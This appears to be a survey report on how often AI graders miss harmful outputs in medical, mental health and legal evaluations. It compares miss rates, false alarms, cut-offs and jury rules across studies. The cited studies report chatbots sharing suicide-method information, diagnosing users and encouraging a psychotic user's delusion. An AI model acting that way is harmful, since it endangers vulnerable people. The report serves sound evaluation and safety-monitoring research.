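The shared diagnoses alone provide weak evidence. They include only one or two discordant pairs, and even if there are two and both favour the jury, McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.5. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Most of the evidence for the published result therefore comes from the jury's good record on 83 diagnoses that the re-score panels did not score.

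It would be a mistake to ignore those 83, however. The researchers chose the re-scored diagnoses at random, so the 12 harmful ones should be fairly typical of the rest. The third row of the table uses all the data by estimating the jury's miss rate from the 95 diagnoses and the panels' behaviour from the 12. It uses the 12 to estimate how often the panels miss a diagnosis that the jury misses, and how often they miss one that the jury catches. The result is as strong as the published one, which means that the overlap does not undermine it. (One small mismatch remains, because the jury's 95 may include some of the ward's own diagnoses, and the re-score panels scored only AI diagnoses.)

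The last row uses the same method with a Dirichlet prior that gives weight 0.5 to each of the three outcomes involving a miss and 8.5 to the outcome in which both evaluators catch the harm. This gives each evaluator's miss rate a Beta(1, 9) prior. The probabilities fall to about their values for separate samples. The weak points of the published comparison are its dependence on the prior and the small number of harmful diagnoses the panels scored.

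Rouillard and colleagues compared the jury with the re-score panels on the same 30 diagnoses for their other measures, but not for severe errors. They resampled these diagnoses 1,000 times and counted how often the jury did better than the re-score panels. On patient safety, the jury's unadjusted scores had the higher rank correlation with the primary panels' scores in 90% of resamples and the higher weighted kappa in 61%. The jury was closer to the primary panels' average score in only 5%, because it scored so strictly.

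The paper's conclusion describes the jury's severe error rate as "significantly lower" than the panels', as does the companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. The abstract says only that it is lower, which is closer to what the data support. A 96.4% probability that the jury's rate is lower leaves a 3.6% probability that it is not, which is more than the 2.5% that a conventional two-sided test allows in each tail. The 95% credible interval for the difference between the rates runs from slightly below zero to about 40 percentage points. The jury probably makes fewer severe errors as the study defines them, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, and some of it may reflect the jury's strictness.

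The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim, that the jury's severe error rate is no more than five percentage points above the panels'. With either prior, the chance that the gap is larger is about 1% or less. This may be the more useful result for a developer who wants to know whether replacing a second group of physicians with the jury would lead to many more severe errors. It applies only to errors of at least three points on the safety scale.

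A better test would not have needed many more expert hours than the original study. If the true rates are 16.7% and 4.2%, Kotawala's formula gives a required sample of about 90 shared harmful diagnoses when the evaluators' misses are unrelated, and about 70 when ρ is 0.3. The primary panels had already identified 95. The re-score panels could have scored all 95, mixed with some safe diagnoses so that panelists could not assume every diagnosis was dangerous.

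### Models for many graders, outputs and raters

Comparing graders two at a time becomes awkward as their number grows. Six graders form 15 pairs, and with 15 tests at the 5% level, at least one difference may well look significant by chance. The graders may also have scored different outputs, and the comparison may involve several human raters with different scoring habits. A hierarchical regression handles the multiple comparisons and the differences between outputs and raters in one model.

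Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose such models for AI graders. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and UK AISI has published the code. Most of their examples concern scores from 1 to 10, but the same approach works for misses. Let *p* be the probability that a particular grader misses a particular harmful output. A simple version of the model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = overall level + grader effect + output effect

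The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a miss, which can take any value, so adding effects always gives a probability between 0 and 1. A grader with a positive effect misses more often than average, and an output with a positive effect is harder than average for every grader. Researchers can add terms for the AI model that wrote the output and for the output's length or language.

The model is hierarchical because the grader effects come from distributions that the model also estimates. Dubois and colleagues use one distribution for humans and another for AI graders. The difference between the two means shows whether AI graders tend to miss more than humans, and the spread of each distribution shows how much graders of that type vary.

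The common distribution also improves the estimates for graders with few data, an effect called partial pooling. In a beta-binomial model, for example, suppose a grader's miss rates in different medical specialties follow Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 10%. If the grader missed 2 of 4 harmful outputs in one specialty, the pooled estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (20 + 4), or 17%, far below the raw 50%. If it missed 50 of 100 in another, the estimate is 52 ÷ 120, or 43%, because 100 outputs are much stronger evidence that the specialty is unusual. A hierarchical model estimates the beta distribution from the data for all the specialties, so researchers don't have to choose it themselves.

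Bowyer and colleagues use a similar model for groups of related questions, and it suits samples with several outputs from each patient. The model gives each patient their own miss rate and estimates how much these rates vary around the overall rate. In their simulations of grouped data, it was the only method whose intervals were accurate at every sample size. Unlike resampling whole cases, it also works when the grader has no misses. But the data then contain almost no information about how much miss rates differ between patients, so the prior largely determines the interval's width.

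A hierarchical model can also separate a grader's general leniency from disagreement about particular outputs. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated scores on which the graders seemed to disagree badly, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for any number of raters, below zero. When the researchers used the fitted model to simulate the scores again without each grader's average leniency or strictness, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from some graders scoring consistently higher or lower than others.

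The same technique could show how much of the jury's advantage in Johannesburg comes from its strict scoring. With a model of the full scores, researchers could remove the jury's overall shift, simulate new scores and recalculate the severe error rate. If the jury still made fewer severe errors than the re-score panels, strictness could not fully explain its advantage.

For this purpose, the model must either include a separate effect for each grader's leniency on harmful outputs or be fitted only to those outputs. A single leniency effect per grader averages over all outputs, most of which are harmless, so a grader that scores harmless outputs strictly and harmful ones leniently could appear neutral.

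*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general version of the framework for AI evaluations. It recommends the framework when data fall into natural groups, when groups differ in size or when there are fewer than about 20 results per evaluation. It also acknowledges that a hierarchical model takes more work than a *t*-test, which needs only one line of code. A hierarchical model requires choosing priors and running a series of checks that the fitting procedure has worked.

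Those checks can fail. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) uses hierarchical models to compare an AI system with several human readers, whose judgements vary. One of its 100 planned test runs failed the checks twice, so the researchers summarised the other 99. The study also shows that there is more than one reasonable way to set up such a model. In one version, the AI's results do not influence the model of the human readers, and in another, the model covers both together. The researchers then test whether their findings hold under different assumptions.

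Partial pooling makes good use of scarce data, but there is too little data here to support a model with an effect for every grader and every output. The three Johannesburg graders and the re-score panels made about 17 severe errors in total, on nine diagnoses, so the priors would determine most of the model's estimates. The model would also provide little information about AI graders or physicians in general. Its estimate of how much AI graders vary would depend on just three graders, and the published rates combine all the re-score panels into one figure, so they don't show how much individual panels differ.

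The paired analysis is enough for comparing two graders on one set of shared outputs. The hierarchical model is worth using when there are perhaps five or more graders, several human raters, or many small groups of outputs whose separate rates matter. It helps most if each grader has scored a good number of harmful outputs and many of the outputs have verdicts from several graders, since otherwise the model can't distinguish a lenient grader from one that happened to receive harder outputs. Even then, Dubois and colleagues advise also fitting a simpler model and generally preferring it if both predict the data about equally well. All their examples use simulated data, and the simpler model did just as well in the example that introduces the hierarchical one.

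## What published studies have found

Severe error rates range from about 5% to 100%, even among studies of mental health alone. Few researchers report the rate itself, so most of the figures below are calculated from other published results, and several rely on counts reconstructed from rounded percentages. The rates vary partly because some graders are better than others, but also because researchers defined harm differently and tested the graders on very different material.

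### Suicide risk and other crises

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Its developers simulated 90 conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, in which AI models played ten fictional users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro replied. Three licensed clinicians separately rated each conversation on five questions: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about suicidal thoughts, guided the user towards human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. For each question, they could choose "best practice", "suboptimal with low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". One serious failure was enough for a rating of "high potential for harm".

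The expert reference was the majority view of the three clinicians, which classed 106 of the 450 ratings (90 conversations times five questions) as high potential for harm. Four AI graders filled in the same form. GPT-5.2 missed 16 of the 106 (15%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the most, 24 (23%). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were within that range. Yet Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.2.

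The difference between the two graders is uncertain. If the 106 ratings were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 10% to 23% for GPT-5.2 and 16% to 31% for Sonnet 4.5. The true intervals are probably wider, because all the conversations came from ten user profiles and some contributed several harmful ratings.

The researchers also report a much smaller figure for leniency. When they compared GPT-4o's ratings with each clinician's separately, GPT-4o underestimated the harm in 61 of 1,350 comparisons, or 4.5%. But the clinician had given a rating of high potential for harm in only 322 of those comparisons, so GPT-4o underestimated 19% of the harmful ratings. Even the 19% excludes any harmful rating that GPT-4o marked "not relevant". GPT-4o also gave a rating of high potential for harm in 53 of the 868 comparisons where the clinician's rating was best practice or suboptimal, a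 false alarm rate of about 6%.

Most of the clinicians' harmful ratings, 279 of 322, were given because the chatbot didn't ask about suicidal thoughts or didn't guide the user properly towards help. GPT-4o was about as strict on these two questions, rating 53% of the conversations harmful compared with the clinicians' 52%.

GPT-4o was far more lenient on the question about whether the chatbot respected the limits of an AI. The clinicians recorded a serious failure in 14% of their ratings on that question, meaning that the chatbot had diagnosed the user or shared information about suicide methods. GPT-4o flagged only 3 of the 90 conversations, so it probably missed many of these failures. The overall miss rate of around 20% doesn't show how serious the misses were, and they may include a chatbot telling a suicidal person about methods.

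All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and trained together on the rating form. They may agree with one another more than outside clinicians would.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of crises, including self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. Each conversation received at least three ratings, which the researchers combined into a consensus for every item on the rating form. Their grader, GPT-4o, matched the consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%.

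Vowels and colleagues conclude that the grader applied the form more consistently than individual clinicians. But a consensus removes many of the individual clinicians' errors, so it is easier to match than another clinician's ratings. If each clinician answers a yes-or-no item correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, two clinicians agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement of 89.4% then implies that *a* is about 94.4%. By this estimate, the grader was about as accurate as one clinician.

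The published figures for VERA-MH show the same effect. GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, higher than the 0.77 among the clinicians. When the researchers added GPT-4o as another rater, the group's alpha was 0.76.

K-Bench's agreement figures can't be converted into a severe error rate, because they combine items the chatbots passed with items they failed. GPT-4o matched the consensus on all 1,270 items about clinical judgement, but chatbots average 99.8 out of 100 on that part of the benchmark, so there were probably very few failures for it to miss. Chatbots do much worse at risk exploration, which is asking questions to find out how much danger someone is in. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus on those items was 87.0%, compared with about 90% for a single clinician by the same calculation as before. The researchers measured agreement on the same conversations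 they used to calibrate the grader, so it could be lower on new ones.

### Low miss rates and their false alarms

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest miss rate in this group of studies. In this system, an AI model plays a client talking to an AI counsellor and revises its approach until the counsellor does something harmful, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. GPT-4o-mini grades each conversation for severity from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counts as harmful.

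To check the grader, two experts separately judged whether the counsellor had been harmful in 100 dialogues. The researchers excluded the dialogues on which an expert was neutral, leaving 86 to 91 for each comparison. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Expert reference | Harmful dialogues missed | Other dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 7 of 82 (9%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
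| Expert B | 4 of 67 (6%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Harmful only if both experts say so | 3 of 62 (5%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The grader missed very few harmful dialogues, but it flagged most of the ones that the experts considered harmless. In the last row, it labeled 75 of 86 dialogues harmful. Labeling all 86 harmful would have missed no harmful ones and agreed with the experts 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the grader. Kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39 in all three comparisons.

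The 67% in the last row somewhat overstates the problem. Expert A called only nine dialogues harmless, so A must have considered at least 15 of the 24 "other" dialogues harmful when B did not. Some of the 16 false alarms are therefore dialogues on which the experts disagreed. But the grader also flagged more than half of the dialogues that each expert individually called harmless.

The design probably made harm easier to catch. A severity score of 2 means only "minimal concern", so the cut-off was very strict. The grader's instructions also named the type of harm the simulated client was trying to provoke, with a definition and an example. A grader screening ordinary conversations would have to detect harm without this information.

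*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) has a better balance between misses and false alarms. It tests whether chatbots respect ethical boundaries when they give mental health support in Chinese. Two experts labelled 100 conversations, agreeing on 92 before they discussed the rest. The grader's accuracy of 87.0%, precision of 90.6% and recall (sensitivity) of 89.2% fit only one natural set of counts: 58 true positives, 7 false negatives, 6 false positives and 29 true negatives. If recall refers to the violations, the grader missed 7 of 65 violations (11%) and flagged 6 of 35 acceptable conversations (17%). If it refers to the acceptable conversations, the grader missed 6 of 35 violations (17%) and flagged 7 of 65 acceptable conversations (11%). Either way, it clearly separated violations from acceptable conversations rather than flagging nearly everything.

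Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) found similarly good overall agreement in a study of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They wrote 16 messages in the voice of people with delusions or hallucinations, based on published case descriptions, and collected replies from four chatbots. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no criteria for an unsafe reply. The two people who applied the criteria had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so their consensus is a weaker reference than the others described here.

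Kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone. On whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, Gemini's kappa was 1.00, so it missed very few of those failures, if any.

The jury's kappa was only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. In one example from Reese and colleagues, a user described having magical powers and being hunted by shadowy forces, and Llama suggested building a protective barrier against them. They don't report how often the jury missed replies like this one, but they suspect that agreement was low because the criterion is abstract, unlike easily checked criteria such as whether a reply mentions a doctor. A developer who saw only the overall figure of 0.74 would not know that the jury was unreliable on one of the main risks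 of talking to someone with psychosis.

### Counselling answers

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest miss rates. The study collected four answers to each of 100 questions that people had posted on a public counselling forum, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. A hundred mental health professionals rated the answers, with five professionals per answer, giving 2,000 evaluations. One scale measured toxicity, meaning language that could harm, stigmatise or dismiss the person asking, from 1 (lowest) to 5.

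The professionals' average toxicity scores ranged from 1.36 for Llama to 2.56 for the therapists. Nine AI graders consistently gave the lowest toxicity scores, including to answers that professionals had flagged as potentially harmful. They scored the human therapists just as leniently, so a preference for AI-written text can't fully explain the low scores.

The graders also had to copy out any sentence that was toxic, was factually wrong or gave medical advice that only a professional should give. Li and colleagues compared these with the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most of the graders found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences, a severe error rate of 100% in both categories. Some found a few of the sentences containing medical advice. Finding the right sentence is harder than judging a whole answer, since a grader could flag the answer because of a different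 sentence. But the uniformly low toxicity scores suggest that the graders seldom flagged answers at all.

In a second test, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six failures, including recommending a particular medication, speculating about symptoms and responding without empathy. Nine chatbots answered every question, and five other practitioners judged whether the intended failure had occurred. Eight AI graders made the same judgement using a definition and an example. The best F1 score was 0.50.

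F1 isn't a miss rate, but one can be estimated from it. The practitioners found the intended failure in about 26% of the answers. If each grader's accuracy and F1 cover all the answers together, then:

caught failures as a share of all answers = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 0.50 × 0.30 ÷ (2 × 0.50), or 15% of all answers. Since 26% of answers contained a failure, the model caught about 57% of the failures and missed 43%. The table shows the estimates for five of the eight graders.

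| Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated severe error rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 0.41 | 66% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 0.35 | 69% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 0.49 | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.49 | 40% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 0.50 | 43% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy of all eight graders even though it missed about two-thirds of the failures. The newer models missed far fewer but raised two or three times as many false alarms, so much of their improvement came from flagging more answers. Judgement also improved somewhat. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged answers with a failure 22 percentage points more often than answers without one, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference was 32 points.

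Many of these failures, such as suggesting a therapy technique or using a judgemental tone, are fairly mild and not comparable to a reply that could lead to a death. The graders are also old by now. The newest is GPT-5, and several had already been superseded when the study appeared.

Two other studies support this but don't report a miss rate. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI graders scored 1,000 conversations that people had already rated on seven qualities. The AI scores broadly followed the human ratings but were systematically too high. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study on detecting invented information and important omissions in mental health chatbots' replies, concludes that current AI graders fail in this setting.

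### Medical letters and legal judgments

In medical documents, the harm usually lies in a factual error rather than in how a chatbot treats a distressed person. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models that a hospital can run on its own computers) as graders of German clinical texts. One part was a pass-or-fail safety check of AI-written letters that explained to cancer patients, in everyday language, what a board of specialists had concluded about their tumours. Two oncologists separately checked 710 segments of these letters and graded the severity of any errors. A segment counted as harmful if either found a major or critical error.

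The best grader was Qwen3 235B with instructions that included the rules from the oncologists' training material. It missed 10% of the harmful segments (95% confidence interval, 5% to 18%). MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, missed 87% with the same kind of instructions.

Even within one family of models, small changes to the model or prompt greatly affected how many harmful segments a grader missed. A version of Qwen3 235B that reasons at length before answering missed 38% of them, though fewer of its warnings were false. The best grader missed 10% when given the rules, but about 35% when given worked examples instead. Examples helped the smaller Qwen3-Next 80B, which caught 17 percentage points more of the harmful segments than it did with basic instructions.

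The grader that missed the fewest harmful segments, 10%, raised so many false alarms that it also had the lowest agreement score, 0.52. Pakull and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. At a 10% miss rate, an AC1 of 0.52 corresponds to flagging roughly a third of the segments without a serious error. This estimate hardly depends on how many of the 710 segments were harmful.

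A second part of the audit suggests that a grader that misses few errors when asked to find them may miss more when it scores general quality. The researchers chose a well-performing grader, gpt-oss-120b, to score summaries of medical reports from 1 to 5. It tended to rate their accuracy higher than clinicians did, which can let errors pass unnoticed. The share of summaries it overrated exceeded the share it underrated by 64 percentage points.

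There is much less evidence from law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three AI models take the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik all did well on the multiple-choice questions but failed the practical part, in which candidates have two hours to write a legal judgment.

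The official examining committee marked the judgments, so its marks are an unusually authoritative expert reference. An AI grader often gave the same work different marks. Because the committee failed every judgment, any pass from the grader would be a missed failure, and there was no good work to test whether the grader would wrongly fail it. Three candidates are also far too few to estimate an error rate. The flaws that Karp and colleagues describe, such as citing the wrong legal provisions, could hurt someone who relied on them, but a failed exam answer is not quite the same as harmful legal advice.

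### Why the rates differ

The table below includes every study in this section with enough data to calculate or estimate a severe error rate. The last column is the share of harmful outputs the grader flagged minus the share of harmless outputs it flagged. A grader that flagged outputs at random would score zero, however many it flagged.

| Study and grader | What counts as harmful | Severe error rate | False alarm rate | Difference in flagging |
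|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Both experts call the dialogue harmful | 5% (3 of 62) | 67% (16 of 24) | 28 points |
| Pakull and colleagues, best of six models | Either oncologist finds a major or critical error | 10% | about 32% | about 58 points |
| *When Support Crosses the Line* | Two experts agree on an ethical violation | 11% (7 of 65) | 17% (6 of 35) | 72 points |
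| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four models | Majority of three clinicians see high potential for harm | 15% to 23% (16 to 24 of 106) | – | – |
| The same study, GPT-4o | One clinician sees high potential for harm | 19% (61 of 322) | 6% (53 of 868) | about 75 points |
| Li and colleagues, eight models, provoked failures | A practitioner sees the intended failure | about 35% to 69% | about 12% to 38% | about 15 to 32 points |
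| Li and colleagues, most of nine models, flagged sentences | Two professionals flag a sentence as toxic or incorrect | 100% | – | – |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest miss rate but was one of the worst graders at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. GPT-4o's miss rate on the suicide-risk conversations was almost four times GPT-4o-mini's on the adversarial counselling dialogues, but GPT-4o raised false alarms far less often. With an equally strict cut-off, GPT-4o might well have missed less.

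The rule for combining expert judgments also changes the rate. Requiring both experts to agree, as in the top row, keeps the clearest cases and removes disputed ones. When expert A alone sets the reference, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though the grader's verdicts stay the same. The oncologists' rule also includes every case that only one of them considered serious, so the 10% in that study was measured against a stricter standard than a rule requiring agreement would set.

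The studies also counted different units. The suicide-risk study counted each of five questions about a conversation separately. If a grader overlooked that a chatbot had diagnosed the user but noticed that it had offered no crisis line, that would count as one miss and one caught harm, although anyone reviewing flagged conversations would see the whole exchange. The share of dangerous conversations that passed without any warning could therefore be well below 15% to 23%. When the unit is a flagged sentence, a grader gets no credit for objecting to a harmful answer for the wrong reason.

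How well graders perform seems to depend heavily on the type of harm. They did well when they could check for something definite, such as a missing referral to a professional. They did badly on tone and subtle encouragement of a delusion, which experts also often disagree about. But no study tested the same grader on both kinds of harm with the same cut-off and enough harmful examples of each, so the size of this effect is unknown.

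Differences between models are easier to establish, because several studies ran different graders on identical outputs. Among the oncology letters, miss rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and only the choice of model and instructions can explain that range. Newer models did not always do better. In CounselBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 missed the most provoked failures, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1. None of the studies tested today's strongest models as graders, so these figures can't show how much less those models might miss. K-Bench scores chatbots as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it uses GPT-4o to grade them.

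Pooling the rates into one average would be a mistake. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5's 24 misses in 106 to GPT-4o-mini's 3 in 62 gives 27 in 168, or 16%, which is neither grader's rate and depends on how much data each team collected. A hierarchical model can allow for differences between studies, but its average would still depend on which definitions of harm the researchers chose. The Johannesburg rates of 3% to 7% would lower that average, largely because that study counted only disagreements of three points or more.

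## Why graders miss harm and how to reduce the misses

A grader may pass a harmful output because it lacks a fact, because its instructions are unclear or because it fails to recognise the danger. Some apparent misses are harmless outputs that the experts mislabelled. Reading the missed cases one at a time shows the cause of each. Developers can then change the instructions, make the cut-off stricter, combine several graders or adjust the scores. Most of these changes also raise false alarms, and one common adjustment can hide harm that the grader had already found.

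### Reviewing missed cases

Rouillard and colleagues list nine harmful diagnoses on which an AI grader or a re-score panel made a severe error, and comment on five.

The error in the stroke case described earlier came from the prompt, which omitted the patient's age, and the remedy is to add it. The standard disease codes attached to each diagnosis could not make up for the omission because they don't distinguish strokes in younger and older patients.

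In another case, the AI's final diagnosis was correct, but its list of possible diagnoses at admission contained errors that the panel considered dangerous. A wrong list can harm a patient if doctors start treatment before the test results arrive. In their explanations, the graders focused on the correct final diagnosis and overlooked the list. This could be a fault in the graders, but the prompt also didn't specify how much the final diagnosis, the list and the clinical reasoning should each count towards safety. Rouillard and colleagues suggest stating these weights.

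The panel misread the AI's diagnosis in the tuberculosis case, so the remedy is to correct the reference label. If the jury was among the evaluators that "missed" this diagnosis, the correction would lower its rate from 4 of 95 to 3 of 94, or 3.2%.

In the other two cases, the panel had noted problems with the CT or MRI scan reports, and these problems affected its diagnosis. The graders saw neither the scans nor the reports, so the fault could lie in the prompt or the reference.

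| Fault | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The grader catches the harm once it has the missing fact or a clearer instruction | Change what the grader receives |
| Grader | The grader still passes the output with full information and clear instructions | Replace or retrain the grader, or use a stricter rule |
| Reference | Experts reverse the label when they reread the case | Correct the label and recheck a sample of the others |

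The first two faults are easy to confuse, but a simple experiment can tell them apart. The developer runs the grader several times with the original prompt, to see whether the miss was due to chance, and then several times with the corrected prompt. If only the corrected prompt leads to a low score, the original prompt was at fault. The developer then needs to test the new prompt on fresh outputs, both harmful and safe, because a prompt rewritten to fix a few known misses will do well on those misses.

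This kind of review depends on knowing exactly what the grader saw, and the two Johannesburg papers give conflicting accounts of that. Rouillard and colleagues say the prompt included the panel's clinical reasoning, while *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* says the graders had no access to it. Saving the full prompt with every score would prevent such confusion.

A clear example of a grader fault comes from mental health. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three AI models scored 3,000 chatbot messages on scales from 0 to 5. The instructions capped the empathy score at 3 if the warmth was only a performance. Where the graders and a psychologist disagreed most, the graders gave such messages 4 or 5 and the psychologist gave them 1 or 2. The rule was already in the prompt, so a clearer prompt would probably not help much. Keeman and Keeman suspect that the models reward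 hollow warmth because developers trained them to produce it.

They also trained a smaller open-weight model on the three models' combined scores, which gave more weight on each scale to the models that their psychologist's ratings supported. The first version caught 40% of the failures marked by the combined scores, up from 22% before training, but it left the crisis warning out of nearly every answer. A later version restored the warning but graded advice and boundaries too harshly. The researchers had tripled every example of a failure in the training data, and 92% of those examples involved advice or boundaries. Repeating only the rarer kinds of failure largely fixed this. The final model agreed with the combined scores on whether a message showed a crisis with a kappa of 0.82, up from 0.65 before training.

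Retraining did not solve the empathy problem because all three models that supplied the training scores shared it. The study also relied on one psychologist, who helped design the scales and worked for the company that built the grader.

### Making the cut-off stricter

A stricter cut-off is the quickest way to reduce misses, and it always has a price unless the grader separates harmful and safe outputs perfectly. Suppose a grader scores 100 harmful and 900 safe outputs from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe):

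| Grader's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 40 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Safe outputs | 9 | 36 | 135 | 360 | 360 |

Raising the cut-off makes the grader stricter:

| Cut-off | Misses | Severe error rate | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 30% | 45 | 5% |
| 4 | 12 | 12% | 180 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 3% | 540 | 60% |

Moving the cut-off from 3 to 4 catches 18 more harmful outputs and adds 135 false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra harmful output caught. Moving it from 4 to 5 catches nine more and adds 360 false alarms, or 40 for each. The best cut-off is 4 for a developer who would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss, and 5 for one who would accept 50. If harm were ten times rarer, each extra harmful output caught would come with roughly ten times as many false alarms.

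Real graders show the same pattern. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the psychologist flagged 12 of 173 messages as showing a crisis. GPT-5.4 mini missed three of the 12 and raised five false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed two and raised 15. Claude caught one more crisis but raised ten more false alarms, which is probably a good trade when a life may be at risk. False alarms made up an even larger share of the warnings from a strict grader that Afrasyab checked on 120 medical answers. Only 15% of its warnings were correct, so it raised more than five false alarms for each unsafe answer it found.

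A threshold that works well for one set of outputs may work poorly for another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a model that scores the harmfulness of users' requests before a chatbot answers. Stricter thresholds let fewer harmful requests through but blocked more legitimate ones, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the dataset. The threshold made relatively little difference on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, so a developer who tested only on AdvBench might think the choice hardly mattered.

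The best threshold also depends on the measure used to pick it. The filter's F1 score for harmful requests was highest at a threshold of 0.60. When the researchers judged the final decisions of a system that combined the filter with the chatbot's own refusals, the best threshold was 0.74. Neither threshold is necessarily right for a developer who cares mainly about misses, because F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

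Changing the cut-off doesn't help when a grader fails to score dangerous outputs lower than safe ones. Keeman and Keeman tested the open-weight model Qwen3 14B as a grader. It gave nearly every message a 4 or 5 and caught only 1.8% of the failures identified by averaging the three larger models' scores. The rank correlation between its overall scores and theirs was 0.01, so a stricter cut-off would have flagged messages almost at random.

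### How much strictness explains in Johannesburg

The Johannesburg jury's strict scoring probably explains some of its low severe error rate. Its safety scores averaged 0.93 points below the primary panels'. If they were all 0.93 points higher, any harmful diagnosis that the jury now scores between 2.07 and 3 points above the panel would count as a severe error.

But strictness does not explain the differences among the AI graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the three and made the largest number of severe errors, while o3 was the most lenient and made the fewest. The table lists each evaluator's average shift from the panels' scores and its scatter, which is how widely its scores vary around the panels' once that shift is removed. The scatter is √(RMSE² − shift²), where RMSE is the published root mean squared difference from the panels' scores.

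| Evaluator | Average points below the panels | Scatter | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.7 | 7.4% |
| Jury | 0.93 | 1.4 | 4.2% |
| Re-score panels | 0.10 | 1.9 | 16.7% |

Evaluators with more scatter tended to have higher severe error rates, which makes sense because a three-point disagreement reflects large random error as well as leniency. The re-score panels had the most scatter and the smallest shift, so the jury would probably keep some of its advantage even if it were no stricter than the physicians. The evidence is thin, though, because the re-score panels scored only 30 diagnoses and the 95% confidence interval for their RMSE runs from about 1.4 to 2.3.

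A direct test would compare the evaluators at the same false alarm rate. The researchers could set the jury's cut-off so that it flags the same share of safe diagnoses as the re-score panels do, then count the harmful diagnoses each evaluator passes. If the jury still passed fewer, it would be better at recognising danger, not merely stricter.

### How a jury combines its scores

Juries usually decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote and average their scores on scales, as Reese and colleagues describe. Neither rule is designed to minimise misses. The Johannesburg data show how much the choice of rule matters, because the published counts reveal how the three graders' errors overlapped.

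Claude Opus 4.1 made five severe errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro seven and o3 three, a total of 15. Rouillard and colleagues report that these fell on eight diagnoses and that a majority of the graders missed five of them. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of diagnoses missed by exactly one, two and three graders. Then:

- a + b + c = 8
- b + c = 5
- a + 2b + 3c = 15

The first two equations give a = 3. The third then becomes 2b + 3c = 12. Since b + c = 5, b = 3 and c = 2. All three graders therefore missed two of the diagnoses.

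| Jury rule | Severe errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the graders (the same as the median score) | 5 of 95 | 5.3% |
| Mean score | 4 of 95 | 4.2% |
| Harmful if any grader says so (the same as the lowest score) | 2 of 95 | 2.1% |

Using the jury's lowest score would have halved its severe errors without a new model or extra cost. It would also have made an already strict jury stricter. The paper doesn't report false alarms under any of these rules, so the table alone isn't enough to tell which is best.

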